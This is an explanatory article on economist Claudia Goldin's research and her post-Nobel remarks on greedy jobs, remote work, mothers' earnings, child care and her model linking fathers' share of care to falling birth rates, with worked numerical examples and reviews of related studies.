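# Claudia Goldin on AI, flexible work and women's earnings since her Nobel Prize

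## Goldin's two main ideas: jobs that reward long hours, and the race between education and technology

Claudia Goldin (born in New York in 1946) is an American economic historian and labor economist at Harvard University. She won the 2023 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences "for having advanced our understanding of women's labour market outcomes", according to the citation in Harvard University's *Bio for Claudia Goldin*. She was the third woman to win the economics prize and the first to win it alone. The prize recognized decades of work on how much American women had worked and earned over the past two centuries or so, which is hard to learn from the standard records. Goldin explained in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Those inequalities are inequalities that occur within households’*, on the day of the prize, that the census used to ask for a single occupation, and many women answered that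 they were housewives even if they also earned money. So she used eighteenth-century business directories and job listings from the 1930s instead. She taught at Wisconsin, Princeton and Pennsylvania before moving in 1990 to Harvard, where she became the first woman with tenure in the economics department, according to the American Academy of Political and Social Science's profile *About Claudia Goldin*.

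Two ideas from Goldin's research underlie much of what she has said since about work, family and technology. She thinks "greedy" jobs, which pay more per hour the longer a person works, account for much of the remaining gap between men's and women's earnings. The other idea, which she developed with Lawrence Katz, her husband and Harvard colleague, is that the wages of college graduates depend on a race between education and technology.

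Goldin has made few public remarks since the prize. She turned down most requests for interviews and speeches in the first weeks, Levin (2023) reported in *Breaking Barriers*, an article for the student newspaper at Cornell, Goldin's old university. Harvard University's *Interviews, Videos, and in the News*, the list on her own web pages, has seven entries from after the announcement, running from a PBS television interview in December 2023 to a Bloomberg Markets interview about falling birth rates in August 2025. Two are talks from the autumn of 2024, a lecture on babies and the macroeconomy at the European Central Bank and "Why Women Won" at Harvard Business School. Another is about the research she did before throwing the first pitch at a Red Sox game. None of the seven mentions AI in its title or description. However, the list is incomplete. It omits an undated interview with the Swiss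 bank UBS and stops in 2025, and a notice on Harvard University's *Claudia Goldin*, the home page, sends readers to a newer site. Her most detailed statement since the prize is the lecture she gave in Stockholm in December 2023 and expanded for print the following year.

### Greedy jobs and couple equity

Until about 1980, the median American woman in full-time, year-round work earned around 59 cents for each dollar the median man earned. The figure is now about 83 cents, as Goldin recounts in her *Nobel Lecture* (2024). The remaining gap puzzles economists because the usual explanations account for less than they once did. Women used to have less schooling and job experience than men, but they now receive 58 percent of bachelor's degrees in the United States, and their experience has largely caught up.

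In *Gender pay gap?*, an excerpt from her book *Career and Family*, Goldin (2023) examines the nearly 500 occupations in the US census and finds that two-thirds of the difference in earnings between men and women lies within occupations. If women had the same mix of occupations as men, with more doctors and fewer nurses, for example, at most a third of the gap would disappear. Goldin does not deny that employers discriminate, but she attributes only a small fraction of the gap to unequal pay for the same work.

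The timing of the earnings gap is a better clue to its cause. Women and men earn nearly the same just after college. In the most recent group of graduates Goldin follows, born around 1978, women started at almost 95 percent of what comparable men earned, but by their late thirties they earned about 80 percent. The gap usually begins to widen a year or two after a child arrives.

Her explanation is based on how some employers pay. Goldin calls an occupation greedy when its hourly wage rises with the number or intensity of hours worked, or is higher on certain days or at certain times of day. Doubling the hours doubles the pay in an ordinary job but more than doubles it in a greedy one.

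An employer may pay more for the sixtieth hour of the week than for the twentieth because, in some kinds of work, one person can't easily stand in for another. Goldin describes a private equity associate who sees a deal through from beginning to end, does the difficult modeling and attends every meeting and late-night dinner. If the firm split that job between two people working half the hours each, both would have to keep up with what the other had heard and promised, and a client who called in the evening might get the wrong one. The single associate's hours are worth more to the firm than the same number split between two people, so the firm pays more for them, often through a bonus or a promotion.

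Pharmacy moved away from rewarding long hours. In the 1970s many male pharmacists in the United States owned their shops and hired women to work in them, and the men earned far more. Then chains and hospitals took over much of the business, and new technology made it easier for one pharmacist to pick up where another had left off. These changes weren't intended to help women, but they made pharmacists good substitutes for one another. Today, Goldin writes, a pharmacist who works part time gives up almost nothing in hourly pay, and the gap between men and women in the occupation is small.

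The pattern across occupations fits this account. Goldin compared men and women working full-time in roughly the 95 best-paid occupations around 2010, adjusting for age, education and hours. Women earned about 79 percent of what men did in business and corporate occupations, and about 91 percent in technology and science. Annual earnings also rise most steeply with hours in business, where workers face more time pressure and have more contact with clients and colleagues. This comparison can't prove that pay for long hours causes the gap, since the occupations differ in many other ways. The history of pharmacy helps here because the gap shrank as the structure of the job changed.

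Jobs within the same occupation can also differ in how greedy they are. One lawyer may work for a high-pressure firm and another for a low-pressure one. In her interview with UBS, Goldin attributes the difference to how each firm organizes its work.

None of this would affect men and women differently if nobody had children or other people to look after. But when a child falls ill at school, somebody has to leave work to collect her. Goldin describes that parent as on call at home, which lets the other parent be on call at the office. If both are on call at the office, nobody is available to collect the child. If both take flexible jobs, they can share the care about equally, which Goldin calls couple equity, but they earn less as a couple.

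In a made-up example, a flexible job pays $50 an hour for 40 hours a week, and a greedy job pays $80 an hour for 60 hours. Over 50 weeks, the flexible job pays $100,000 and the greedy job pays $240,000.

| Illustrative couple | One partner earns | The other earns | Together | Who is on call at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flexible jobs | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Either |
| One of each | $100,000 | $240,000 | $340,000 | The partner in the flexible job |
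| Two greedy jobs | $240,000 | $240,000 | $480,000 | Nobody |

In Goldin's model, a couple with children at home can't choose the bottom row, so they choose between the other two. Couple equity costs this couple $140,000 a year, which is a strong reason to give it up even if both partners believe in it. The partner who moves from the flexible job to the greedy one works an extra 1,000 hours a year and earns an extra $140,000, or $140 for each extra hour, nearly three times the flexible wage.

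If they take one job of each kind and the woman takes the flexible one, she earns 42 cents for each dollar he earns over the year. Part of the gap comes from her shorter hours, but she also earns only 62.5 cents an hour for each dollar he earns an hour, even though they may have the same degree and neither employer has treated her worse than it would treat a man in her job. If both jobs paid $50 an hour, his longer week would put him $50,000 ahead. The other $90,000 of the gap comes from his higher hourly rate.

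The financial gain from specializing is the same whichever partner takes the greedy job. It is usually the man, which Goldin attributes to social norms and a long history of women doing the caring. Same-sex couples raising a child have the same incentive to specialize and may also end up with one high earner and one low earner, but their choice adds nothing to the earnings gap between men and women. A single mother has no partner to divide the work with, and Goldin describes her life, rather than her job, as greedy.

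Goldin argues that this theory applies to lower-paid jobs as well as to banking. She cites a study by Valentin Bolotnyy and Natalia Emanuel of unionized public transportation workers, among whom men and women in the same job are on the same pay scale. The women still earned 89 cents for each dollar the men earned, because the men took more of the overtime and hardship pay while the women wanted predictable schedules.

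In the example, hours and hourly pay differ by about the same proportion, but in the wider population most of the fall in mothers' earnings comes from working fewer hours or leaving work, and less of it from lower hourly pay. Goldin cites Patricia Cortés and Jessica Pan, who found that American mothers' earnings relative to fathers' were still down by 37 percent ten years after a first birth, counting the women who had stopped earning. Economists call this the motherhood penalty, which Goldin thinks is an unfortunate name for what comes with the gift of life. Goldin, Sari Kerr and Claudia Olivetti found that, among Americans born in the early 1960s, mothers in their early forties earned 45 percent of what fathers did. The lower pay of mothers and the higher pay of fathers accounted for 60 percent of that gap, and the rest would have existed without children. Greedy jobs may well explain some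 of the rest, but so could bias and stereotyping, which Goldin was careful not to dismiss when she spoke to Levin.

She sees two ways to shrink the gap. Men could take the flexible job as often as women do, which would even out men's and women's average pay but leave each couple as unequal as before. Or employers could make the flexible job pay better or the greedy one demand less, and she thinks remote work has done some of both.

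For decades the incentives moved in the opposite direction. Pay for the highest-earning Americans has soared since the early 1980s, and it rose fastest in fields like finance, where hours are long and inflexible. Goldin suggests this may be an important reason the gender earnings gap among college graduates has barely moved, even as women's credentials improved. In the example, if the greedy job paid $100 an hour and the flexible job stayed at $50, couple equity would cost $200,000 a year instead of $140,000.

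### The race between education and technology

Part of that rise in inequality was a growing divide between people with and without a college degree, which Goldin and Katz explain as the result of a race between education and technology. In their account, new technology tends to raise the demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges raise the supply. The college wage premium falls when supply grows faster than demand and rises when supply lags behind. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen proposed the idea in 1974, and Goldin and Katz applied it to a century of American wages in a 2008 book.

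Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, set out the mathematics. They assume that the economy produces its output with two kinds of labor, college and non-college, and that either can replace the other to some extent but not perfectly. (People with some college but no degree count half toward each group.) If employers pay each group what one more of its workers would add to output, the ratio of the two wages follows:

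ln(college wage / non-college wage) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(college workers / non-college workers)]

The left side is the logarithm of the college wage premium. D is the relative demand for graduates. It rises when technology shifts more of the economy's tasks to graduates or, if σ is above 1, makes graduates more productive relative to other workers. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. The larger it is, the less an increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers their relative wage. Autor and colleagues estimate σ at about 1.62, which means that 10 percent more graduates relative to other workers lowers the premium by around 6 percent.

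Suppose σ is 1.6 and demand grows by 3 log points a year. (For small changes, a log point is about 1 percent.) If the relative supply of graduates grows by 2 log points a year, the premium rises by (3 − 2)/1.6, or about 0.6 log points a year. If supply grows by 4 log points a year, the premium falls by the same amount. Technology raises demand equally in both cases, so whether the premium rises or falls depends on how many graduates the colleges produce.

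Roughly this happened in the United States. From 1939 to 1979 the relative supply of college workers grew by about 3.1 log points a year, and the premium gradually fell. From 1979 to 2017 supply growth slowed to about 2.1 log points a year, and the premium rose from 0.40 to 0.674, so college workers went from earning about 49 percent more than other workers to about 96 percent more. The formula implies that demand grew by about 2.7 log points a year in the earlier period and 3.3 in the later one, a small increase. Autor and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the change between the two periods to the slowdown in supply. In *The Race between Education and Technology*, Goldin and Katz (2007) describe a similar effect of supply in an earlier generation. High schools spread across the country from around 1910, and the extra supply of educated workers did much to narrow wage differences.

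The weak spot is D, which nobody observes directly. Autor and colleagues assume that demand follows a smooth trend and fit the trend to the wage data, so anything else that moves wages slowly over decades, such as the decline of unions or a falling real minimum wage, can be mistaken for technology. They acknowledge this and point to other evidence that technology was at work, such as firms that hired more graduates even as graduates became more expensive. The value of σ is also debatable. Economists at the Cleveland Fed (2025), a regional bank of the US central bank, allowed for easier substitution than earlier studies had and found much less growth in the relative efficiency of college-educated labor.

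Even so, the fit over the twentieth century is impressive for such a simple model. It misses the steep fall in the premium in the 1940s, when wartime wage controls and strong unions narrowed pay differences, and some of the ups and downs around 1980. It also explains little about inequality among graduates, because it puts them all in a single group. That limitation matters more now, since rising returns to education account for 75 percent of the growth in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 38 percent from 2000 to 2017. The largest part of the recent growth has been among people with degrees, who are also the most likely to be choosing between a greedy job and a flexible one.

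Katz (2025) judges in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that the framework explains most of the movement in American wages from the nineteenth century to around 2015. Since then the college wage premium has been flat, and lower than the model predicts. Katz's slides for the talk list remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons, each with a question mark. More recently the premium has started to fall, from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to an abstract by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). They estimate that relative demand for college workers is now in its first sustained decline in data going back to 1914.

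## What she says remote and hybrid work does to demanding jobs

Goldin discussed remote work in several interviews the week she won the prize, focusing largely on business travel. On October 12, 2023, she told Bloomberg Television that the pandemic had a silver lining. Companies had sent people to Beijing, Tokyo, Zurich and Paris to arrange mergers and sign contracts, which they could always have done remotely. She expected less travel to make greedy jobs more flexible, according to Taylor's *New Nobel Prize winner Claudia Goldin* (2023), an article in Fortune. She also thought flexible jobs were becoming more productive. She said someone who could work only 25 hours a week had little chance of promotion, but would do much better by adding some remote work.

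She said orders to return to the office "certainly could" undo some of this progress, but many of them were for hybrid schedules, and they wouldn't necessarily bring back the old business travel. Bloomberg's own report, which eBusiness Weekly in Zimbabwe reprinted, leads with the hopeful part of her answer, that the return to the office doesn't have to undo women's gains.

She said more about the risks in an interview for the American radio program Marketplace, which Brancaccio, Rosas and Soderstrom (2023) published the next day. As an example, she said two lawyers with children might give up $60,000 a year or more if both took flexible jobs. She said firms may pass over a part-timer for promotion, but someone who works three days in the office and two at home counts as a full-timer. She thought that was "probably a step forward" even if most people working from home were women. But she warned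 firms against creating "a female enclave" of remote workers, which would add to occupational segregation.

Goldin gave the undated interview in UBS's *Remote work and its impact on women working from home* after winning the prize. The bank reports her as saying that about 5 percent of Americans worked remotely before the pandemic and close to 30 percent do now. She gave the example of a job that once required a trip to Tokyo every other weekend or to Zurich every month, and no longer does. She said the heads of many large companies want everyone back in the office, but "it's just not happening".

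UBS also warns that remote workers, especially women, may miss out on promotions, prominent projects and mentoring. Those warnings are mostly the bank's paraphrase of Goldin's views and research. Only the direct quotations are clearly hers, and none is a warning.

The 30 percent figure may refer to days rather than people. In *Effect of Remote Work on the Child Penalty*, Gulek and Langer (2026) report that Americans now work remotely on roughly 30 percent of workdays. In *Who Works from Home?*, Goldman and Gallagher Robbins (2026) report that just over one in five workers telework for at least some of their hours. The two estimates probably come from different surveys or definitions, since a fifth of workers can hardly account for 30 percent of workdays. Still, Goldman and Gallagher Robbins find that working from home is nearly four times as common as before the pandemic, so Goldin is right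 that it has lasted.

She is also partly right about the orders to return to the office. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, used badge records to track software engineers at a large online retailer. The engineers came in 0.6 days a week on average when the firm encouraged two and 1.9 when it called for three, so they came in more but still fell well short of the order.

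In March 2026, Goldin told Charter (2026), a publication about the workplace, that she still saw little sign of a large return to the office outside the federal government. She added that she was speaking from her bubble in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where many students go on to fully remote jobs and would like more company. Her main advice to employers was to ask whether people really are more effective when they put in more hours, and to build teams whose members can substitute for one another. She wanted as few people as possible to be "utterly indispensable", so that when the school nurse calls, a parent can hand the client to a colleague and leave.

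### The two effects on the price of couple equity

Goldin describes two separate changes. First, a video call replaces the trip to Tokyo, so the economy needs fewer greedy jobs, or those jobs demand less. A parent who has to stay near the school can then apply for them, and with more people able to do the work, employers may not have to pay such a large premium. Second, flexible jobs become more productive, so employers can afford to pay more for them.

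Suppose that, in the earlier example of the couple, pay in the greedy job falls from $80 to $65 an hour and pay in the flexible job rises from $50 to $55, while the hours stay at 60 and 40 a week. The new pay rates, like the original ones, are made up.

| Hourly pay | Flexible job, per year | Greedy job, per year | Yearly cost of couple equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: $50 and $80 | $100,000 | $240,000 | $140,000 |
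| Only greedy pay changes: $50 and $65 | $100,000 | $195,000 | $95,000 |
| Only flexible pay changes: $55 and $80 | $110,000 | $240,000 | $130,000 |
| Both change: $55 and $65 | $110,000 | $195,000 | $85,000 |

Couple equity now costs $85,000 a year instead of $140,000. The partner in the flexible job earns 56 cents for each dollar the other earns, up from 42 cents. Most of the change comes from the greedy job, partly because its pay falls by $15 an hour, while the flexible job's pay rises by $5. A couple with one job of each kind would earn $305,000 a year instead of $340,000, so not everyone would welcome this route to equality.

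Remote work could also help without changing anyone's pay. If a greedy job no longer requires travel and lets a parent finish the day's work after the children are in bed, both parents in some couples might manage to hold one, which Goldin's model otherwise rules out.

### Why pharmacists can go home on time

Less travel doesn't remove the reason for the pay premium in greedy jobs, though. An associate who closes a deal by video may still be the only person who knows the details, and the client can still call her at ten at night. In Goldin's theory, the premium shrinks when a colleague can fill in for her, as happened in American pharmacy.

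Fast Company Middle East credits database systems with making pharmacy less dependent on any one person. With shared records, a customer can drop off a prescription in the morning and collect it from a different pharmacist in the evening. Two pharmacists working 30 hours each are worth about as much to a chain as one working 60, so the chain has little reason to pay more per hour for the longer week. If the couple's greedy job also stopped paying more per hour for long weeks, couple equity would cost only $50,000 a year, the ordinary pay for the extra hours.

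Pharmacists gained this flexibility without working from home. In *Has the Rise of Work from Home Reduced the Motherhood Penalty*, Harrington and Kahn (2025) name pharmacy as a traditionally family-friendly field that the rise of remote work left relatively unaffected. A law firm could let everyone work from home on Fridays and still have a partner whom no colleague can replace. Goldin's advice to Charter addresses this lack of substitutes, as did her advice on Bloomberg in 2023, when she told young women to look for workplaces where others could fill in for them.

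### Mothers' hours and earnings

Even so, working from home may make up for some of the inflexibility. Harrington and Kahn compared American women with different college degrees in the years before the pandemic, when faster internet made remote work easier, more so in fields like marketing than in education. For every 10 percent increase in the share of people working mainly from home, the employment gap between mothers and other women narrowed by 0.78 percentage points. The link appeared only in the half of degrees that lead to less flexible jobs, such as those with frequent deadlines and important client relationships. Goldin's theory suggests that remote work should matter most in these jobs.

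This result is surprisingly large. A 10 percent increase in working mainly from home was only about 0.6 percentage points, so mothers' relative employment rose by more than the share of people who made that switch. That could make sense if many more mothers gained the option of staying home occasionally, for example with a sick child. But something else may have been helping mothers in those fields.

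Gulek and Langer think something other than remote work explains the rise in mothers' employment. They found that mothers in occupations that later went remote had been catching up in employment since the early 2000s, well before most of them could work from home. To allow for this, they matched each occupation with a weighted mix of others in which the motherhood penalty had followed a similar path before the pandemic. They then checked whether the penalty shrank more where the share of job advertisements offering remote work grew more. After this adjustment, the link between remote work and mothers' employment disappeared.

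However, employed mothers worked longer hours. Each extra percentage point of remote work raised their hours by 0.23 percent, or about 2 percent in the average remote occupation. That offset about one-sixth of the hours mothers lose after a birth. They moved from part-time to full-time weeks, much as Goldin had suggested on Marketplace. The estimate was positive in all 12 versions of the analysis but statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only five.

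Despite the longer hours, Gulek and Langer found no significant effect on mothers' income or hourly wages, though their income estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain. One possible reason, based on time diaries, is that mothers spent more time minding a child while doing paid work. In remote occupations, this time rose from 12 to 31 minutes a day on average for mothers and from 13 to 23 minutes for fathers. Most parents did none of this, so the averages reflect a minority who did a lot. Some mothers may also have accepted lower pay in return for working at home.

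The most encouraging evidence comes from Italy. *Workplace Flexibility and the Motherhood Penalty* (Basso, De Paola and colleagues, 2026) links records of every remote-work contract to workers' earnings and their children's births. It compares mothers in industries and places where remote work was more or less feasible before the pandemic. Going from low to high feasibility, roughly from a manufacturing job to a web-related one, raised a mother's earnings after childbirth by about 980 euros. It raised her chance of having a remote contract by only 13 percentage points, so the effect of getting a contract must be much larger. Basso and colleagues estimate that a contract offsets about 77 percent of the fall in earnings around childbirth.

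That estimate depends on the assumption that these industries and places didn't become better for mothers in some other way. Basso and colleagues found no matching change in firms' sales or coworkers' earnings, which supports that assumption. A contract may bring more control over one's schedule as well as permission to work at home, so the 77 percent can't be attributed to location alone.

Two further results fit Goldin's account well. The gains were larger in greedy occupations, and a father's access to remote work raised the mother's earnings by up to about 630 euros but didn't change his own. But the Italian mothers' wages didn't rise. They earned more because they worked more weeks and less part-time. Neither the Italian nor the American study provides evidence of the higher hourly pay for flexible work in the example above, though neither directly measures how the premium for long hours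 has changed.

Even the Italian effect is modest when averaged over everyone. Basso and colleagues followed a generation in which women's earnings relative to men's fell by 19 percentage points between the ages of 25 and 40. They calculate that current levels of remote work would have reduced that fall by 2 points, and remote contracts in every suitable job by 5.6 points.

Other research gives more reason for caution. Married women's participation in the American labor force reached a record after the pandemic, and *Explaining the Married Women's Participation Boom* (Pilla 2025) traces the rise to jobs that people can do from home. But Pilla also finds that married women's wages became more compressed, and writes of a "flexibility trap". *Remote Work Solidifies Traditional Roles* describes how Jean-Victor Alipour estimated the effects of remote work in Germany by 2022, based on how feasible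 it was in people's 2019 jobs. According to Gulek and Langer, he found that remote work shifted women's time from paid to domestic work, while men's time changed little.

Women may also have to accept lower pay for the flexibility. *Can Remote Work Narrow Gender Gaps in Greedy Jobs?* (Harrington and Kahn, 2026) uses a survey in which people chose between hypothetical jobs. Among those working more than 40 hours a week, women would give up 15.9 percent of their pay to work from home, and men only 2.4 percent. If an employer took the full 15.9 percent out of the $80 job, a woman doing it from home would earn about $67 an hour. She would be far better off than in the flexible job, but she would earn 84 cents for each dollar paid to a man doing the same work in the office. The comparison between women and men is less certain for parents, because the group most likely to have children included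 only 46 women who worked long hours.

### Mentoring and promotion

Remote work may deprive women of feedback earlier in their careers. Before the pandemic, some of the retailer's engineers sat with their whole team, while others had teammates in another building or city. Emanuel and colleagues compared these groups before and after the offices closed and everyone worked remotely. Sitting near teammates had raised the number of comments engineers received on their code by 18.3 percent. Young engineers, new hires and women lost the most feedback when the offices closed.

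Experienced engineers wrote more code when they worked away from their teammates, because they spent less time helping them. Pallais (2024) explains in *How Remote Work Impacts Women* that junior women received 40 percent more feedback when they sat near colleagues, and that senior women got less done because of the mentoring. In an earlier version of the study, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) found that working near colleagues reduced pay raises at first but increased them later.

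Only 17 percent of the female engineers had children, so these results are weak evidence about mothers. They still matter for Goldin's argument because the earnings gap depends on what women earn in their thirties, and a woman who learned less at 25 may have a weaker career to protect when she has a child. A schedule that suits a mother of 35 could be bad for a new graduate.

Hybrid work doesn't automatically solve this. When a new hire in another location joined a team that had sat together, the original teammates gave one another less feedback too, probably because the team's meetings moved online. A junior engineer gains little from coming into the office on days when her colleagues stay home. Goldin similarly told Charter that the challenge for personnel managers is to have enough of a group in the office that people want to come in.

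There is less evidence on promotion. Men who work remotely are promoted as often as men in the office, but women who work remotely are promoted about half as often as either group, according to Journal du Net's *Les femmes en télétravail sont presque deux fois moins promues* (2026). This looks like the penalty UBS warned about, but comparing remote women with men can't separate the effect of remote work from other reasons women are promoted less.

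*Cornell study finds no clear hiring preference against mothers* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a hiring experiment at Cornell University. Participants preferred a woman without children to a mother for an in-person job but showed no statistically significant preference when the job was remote. They still expected the employer to favor the woman without children for both jobs.

### How sure Goldin is

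Goldin sounds most certain about what has already changed. She says people can now sign contracts without flying to Zurich, and she thinks orders to return to the office have largely failed. On Marketplace, she said she thought remote work was already narrowing the gap, because women who had been on call at home could take jobs that used to require travel.

She is more guarded about how far this will go. She told UBS that remote work will reduce the need for greedy jobs "at some point". On Bloomberg, she said that whether the gains last "just depends on what firms are doing". She recalled for Charter a pandemic photograph of a father working in his home office while the mother held a phone and looked after their child in the bathroom, and said only that working from home "may" be more equal now.

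Goldin, Marianne Bertrand and Katz followed graduates of a leading business school and found that women's earnings and employment fell behind men's as the women had children. In *Will the Rise of WFH Increase the Likelihood that Women Work*, Kahn makes a bolder forecast than Goldin, predicting that future graduates will be less likely to repeat that pattern, and calls for tests of the prediction. Goldin hasn't put a number or a date on her own expectation in any of these interviews.

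## What flexible jobs leave unsolved: child care, fathers and bargaining over pay

Even if employers follow Goldin's advice and let colleagues cover for a parent who has to leave, someone still has to look after the child, usually the mother. When Charter asked Goldin whether couple equity was a problem of workplaces, culture or society, she said, "It's all three, for sure." Much of what she has said since 2024 concerns culture and society.

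### Child care as a public service

In Catalyst's *Dr. Claudia Goldin talks childcare and greedy jobs* (2024), an interviewer asked Goldin what work remained, and she named care first. She said the pandemic had shown that schools not only teach children but also keep them safe, which lets parents work. Older relatives need care too. In an August 2025 interview for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, she said a greedy job makes it difficult, for example, to take a child to the dentist or a sick father to an orthopedic appointment.

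Goldin sees no reason for employers to provide child care. She told Charter that employers should get their states to copy New Mexico's policy. By her account, the state made child care free about three years ago for families earning up to around four times the federal poverty level, and dropped the income limit in November 2025. "Employers don't provide public school," she said. She didn't elaborate, but one argument for her view is that parents who get child care through an employer lose it when they leave the job.

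In *Moms’ Long Path to Having It All*, a review of Goldin's book *Career and Family*, VerBruggen objects to this remedy, arguing that child-care subsidies shortchange parents who stay at home. He also thinks Goldin neglects the possibility that men and women differ, on average, in how they want to divide their time between career and family.

Goldin doesn't think public care is enough. She told the Hoover Institution that parents can't outsource everything, and that if they did, they would have to ask why they had children. So a mother's earnings also depend on how much of the remaining care the father does.

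### Dads, duds and the value of a degree

Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, turns this into a theory of falling birth rates. Women can now get more education, build careers and control when they have children. But they can keep the rewards of that education after having a child only if the father shares the care, and he cannot prove beforehand that he will. Goldin calls the men who share the care "dads" and the others "duds". "Why have a child if it means giving up one's future income," she asked the audience, according to Axios' *A solution to declining birth rates?* (2025).

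Women in her model live for two periods. In the first, a woman either works or, if she can gain from it, goes to college. In the second, she works and may have one child. A job that doesn't require a degree pays w per period, and a graduate job pays more, W. Having a child is worth K, measured in the same units as pay. A fraction p of men are dependable fathers. Everyone knows p, but a woman learns only after the birth whether her child's father is dependable. If he isn't, a graduate can't both care for the child and do the graduate job, so her pay falls from W to w. A woman without a degree earns w whatever the father does.

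Suppose w is $1 million and W is $3 million. The table compares two worlds, one in which a child is worth $0.5 million to a woman and one in which a child is worth $1.5 million. All these numbers are made up.

| Choice | Lifetime value if a child is worth $0.5 million | Lifetime value if a child is worth $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| No college, one child | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| College, no child | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
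| College and a child, dependable father | $3.5 million | $4.5 million |
| College and a child, undependable father | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| College and a child, on average, if 40% of men are dependable | $2.3 million | $3.3 million |
| College and a child, on average, if 80% of men are dependable | $3.1 million | $4.1 million |

When a child is worth $0.5 million to a woman and 40 percent of men are dependable, a graduate who has a child faces a 60 percent chance of losing $2 million in pay. Her expected loss of $1.2 million is more than the child is worth to her, so she takes the degree and has no children. If 80 percent of men are dependable, the expected loss falls to $0.4 million and she has the child. In general, a graduate has a child if its value to her, K, is greater than her expected loss, (1 − p) × (W − w). In this example, the share of dependable men, p, must be above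 75 percent.

When a child is worth $1.5 million to her, she has the child and gives up college instead. With 40 percent of men dependable, she would expect to earn $1.8 million as a mother with a degree, less than the $2 million she can earn in two periods without college. If more than half of men are dependable, she goes to college and has the child.

(The paper's own condition for going to college, W > 2w + K(1 − p), gives a different answer. It would send the woman in the last example to college even when only 40 percent of men are dependable. That condition doesn't follow from the four payoffs Goldin lists, which are the first four rows of the table.)

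Mothers earn less on average even when most men are dependable. If 80 percent of men are, one graduate mother in five still earns only $1 million, so graduate mothers average $2.6 million, 13 percent less than graduates without children. Women need more certainty about a partner when greedy jobs pay more. If the graduate job paid $4 million instead of $3 million, a woman who valued a child at $0.5 million would want at least an 83 percent chance of a dependable father, up from 75 percent. At the original pay, public child care that halved the $2 million loss for a mother with an undependable partner would lower the chance she needs to 50 percent.

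The assumption that a woman learns nothing about the father before the birth is extreme. Steven Davis, the economist who interviewed Goldin for the Hoover Institution, suggested that a woman who has lived with a man for years has seen whether he washes the dishes. "Let's see what happens when the baby arrives," Goldin replied, though she agreed that a better model would let p vary between men.

### Housework and birth rates in 12 countries

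Goldin's main evidence on fathers is a comparison of 12 rich countries. Women do 3.1 hours more unpaid housework and care a day than men in Japan, and 3 hours more in Italy. The two countries' total fertility rates, roughly the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, were 1.36 and 1.27 in 2019. In Sweden and Denmark, the gap between women and men is under an hour and the fertility rate was about 1.7. Across all 12 countries, each additional hour in the gap is associated with about 0.2 fewer children per woman, and the gap accounts for 46 percent of the variation in fertility.

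This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Goldin chose six of the countries for their moderate fertility and the other six for their very low fertility, leaving out countries in between and others that might not fit. With only 12 countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of housework from that of other differences between countries such as Sweden and Japan, including subsidized child care. On the other hand, Japan now guarantees fathers more than 30 weeks of paid leave, the most among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and Goldin finds little effect on births so far. That fits her view that policy can't easily replace a change in what men do at home, although this is a poor test if fathers don't take the leave.

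She attributes the difference between the two groups to how fast their economies grew. Greece, Italy, Japan, Korea, Portugal and Spain stagnated in the first half of the twentieth century and then grew very quickly. On average, half of their people lived in rural areas in 1960, compared with 29 percent in the other group. When families moved to the city, daughters gained a great deal by abandoning their parents' way of life, while sons gained by keeping the custom that women did the housework.

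A second model in the paper describes this conflict. Each person's desired number of children is a mixture of the parents' norm and what suits present conditions, and men put more weight on the norm. Higher incomes lower the number that suits present conditions. This gives

men's desired number / women's desired number = (income now / parents' income)^(δ × (a − b))

where a and b are the weights that men and women put on the inherited norm, and δ measures how strongly income reduces desired births. If a is 0.8, b is 0.4 and δ is 0.5, men want 15 percent more children than women when income has doubled in a generation, and 38 percent more when it has grown fivefold. Goldin then assumes that women come closer to their husbands' wishes the more equally the couple shares the work. She cites surveys by Matthias Doepke and Fabian Kindermann in support. Among couples who already had a child, they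 found that women wanted fewer further births than their husbands in countries where mothers did much more of the child care.

The theory applies less clearly to the United States. Goldin told the Hoover Institution that she was unsure how much mismatch remains in the country. The share of American women with degrees who never had a child fell from 28 percent of those born in 1955 to 17.5 percent of those born in 1974, largely because more of them had children late, with the help of reproductive technology.

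### The 2026 paper and the objections

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported on a Goldin working paper about dads and duds (Foxman, 2026, *Nobel laureate Goldin says male 'duds' are weighing on birth rates*). *The Rise of Female Autonomy and the Decline of Fertility* (Goldin, 2026) continues the research in her Jackson Hole paper, and parts of the two abstracts are nearly identical. But it is a new paper rather than a revision, with its own number in the working paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research. The bureau had issued the Jackson Hole paper in September 2025 and a revision of it that October.

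A weakness of the Jackson Hole model is that it includes what mothers lose but not what fathers lose. In the model, a dependable father costs his family nothing. In the earlier example of the couple, though, the partner who gives up the greedy job loses $140,000 a year. Leaving this out makes men's reluctance look like pure attachment to tradition, when some of it may come from the same pay structure that holds women back. Goldin does include the father's sacrifice when she talks about couples. She told Pringle (2026), in *Women want ‘dads,’ not ‘duds’*, that couple equity means both partners are "willing to give up a certain amount of income and prestige" to raise children.

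Richard Reeves, president of the American Institute for Boys and Men, worries that Goldin's idea of a dependable father is too narrow and ignores couples who swap roles over time. Goldin answered that her definition allows some variation, but that a few years in the lesser job can do lasting damage. She told Foxman that if the woman takes the part-time lawyer position and the man the full-time one, by 45 "one of them is a partner and one of them is nothing".

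Others object that births have kept falling while men have done more at home. Pringle notes that over the past decade American men's hours of household work have risen slightly and women's have fallen slightly. Lyman Stone of the Institute for Family Studies told Foxman that models linking gender equality to fertility "continuously fail to predict reality".

Goldin's model can accommodate this. If graduate pay rises faster than men change, a woman has more to lose and will want better odds. Goldin also pointed out to Davis that some women, now that they have a choice, want no children, so even a perfect match between partners wouldn't bring fertility back to two children per woman. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute, because nobody observes p directly and any fall in births can be explained by saying that p rose too slowly.

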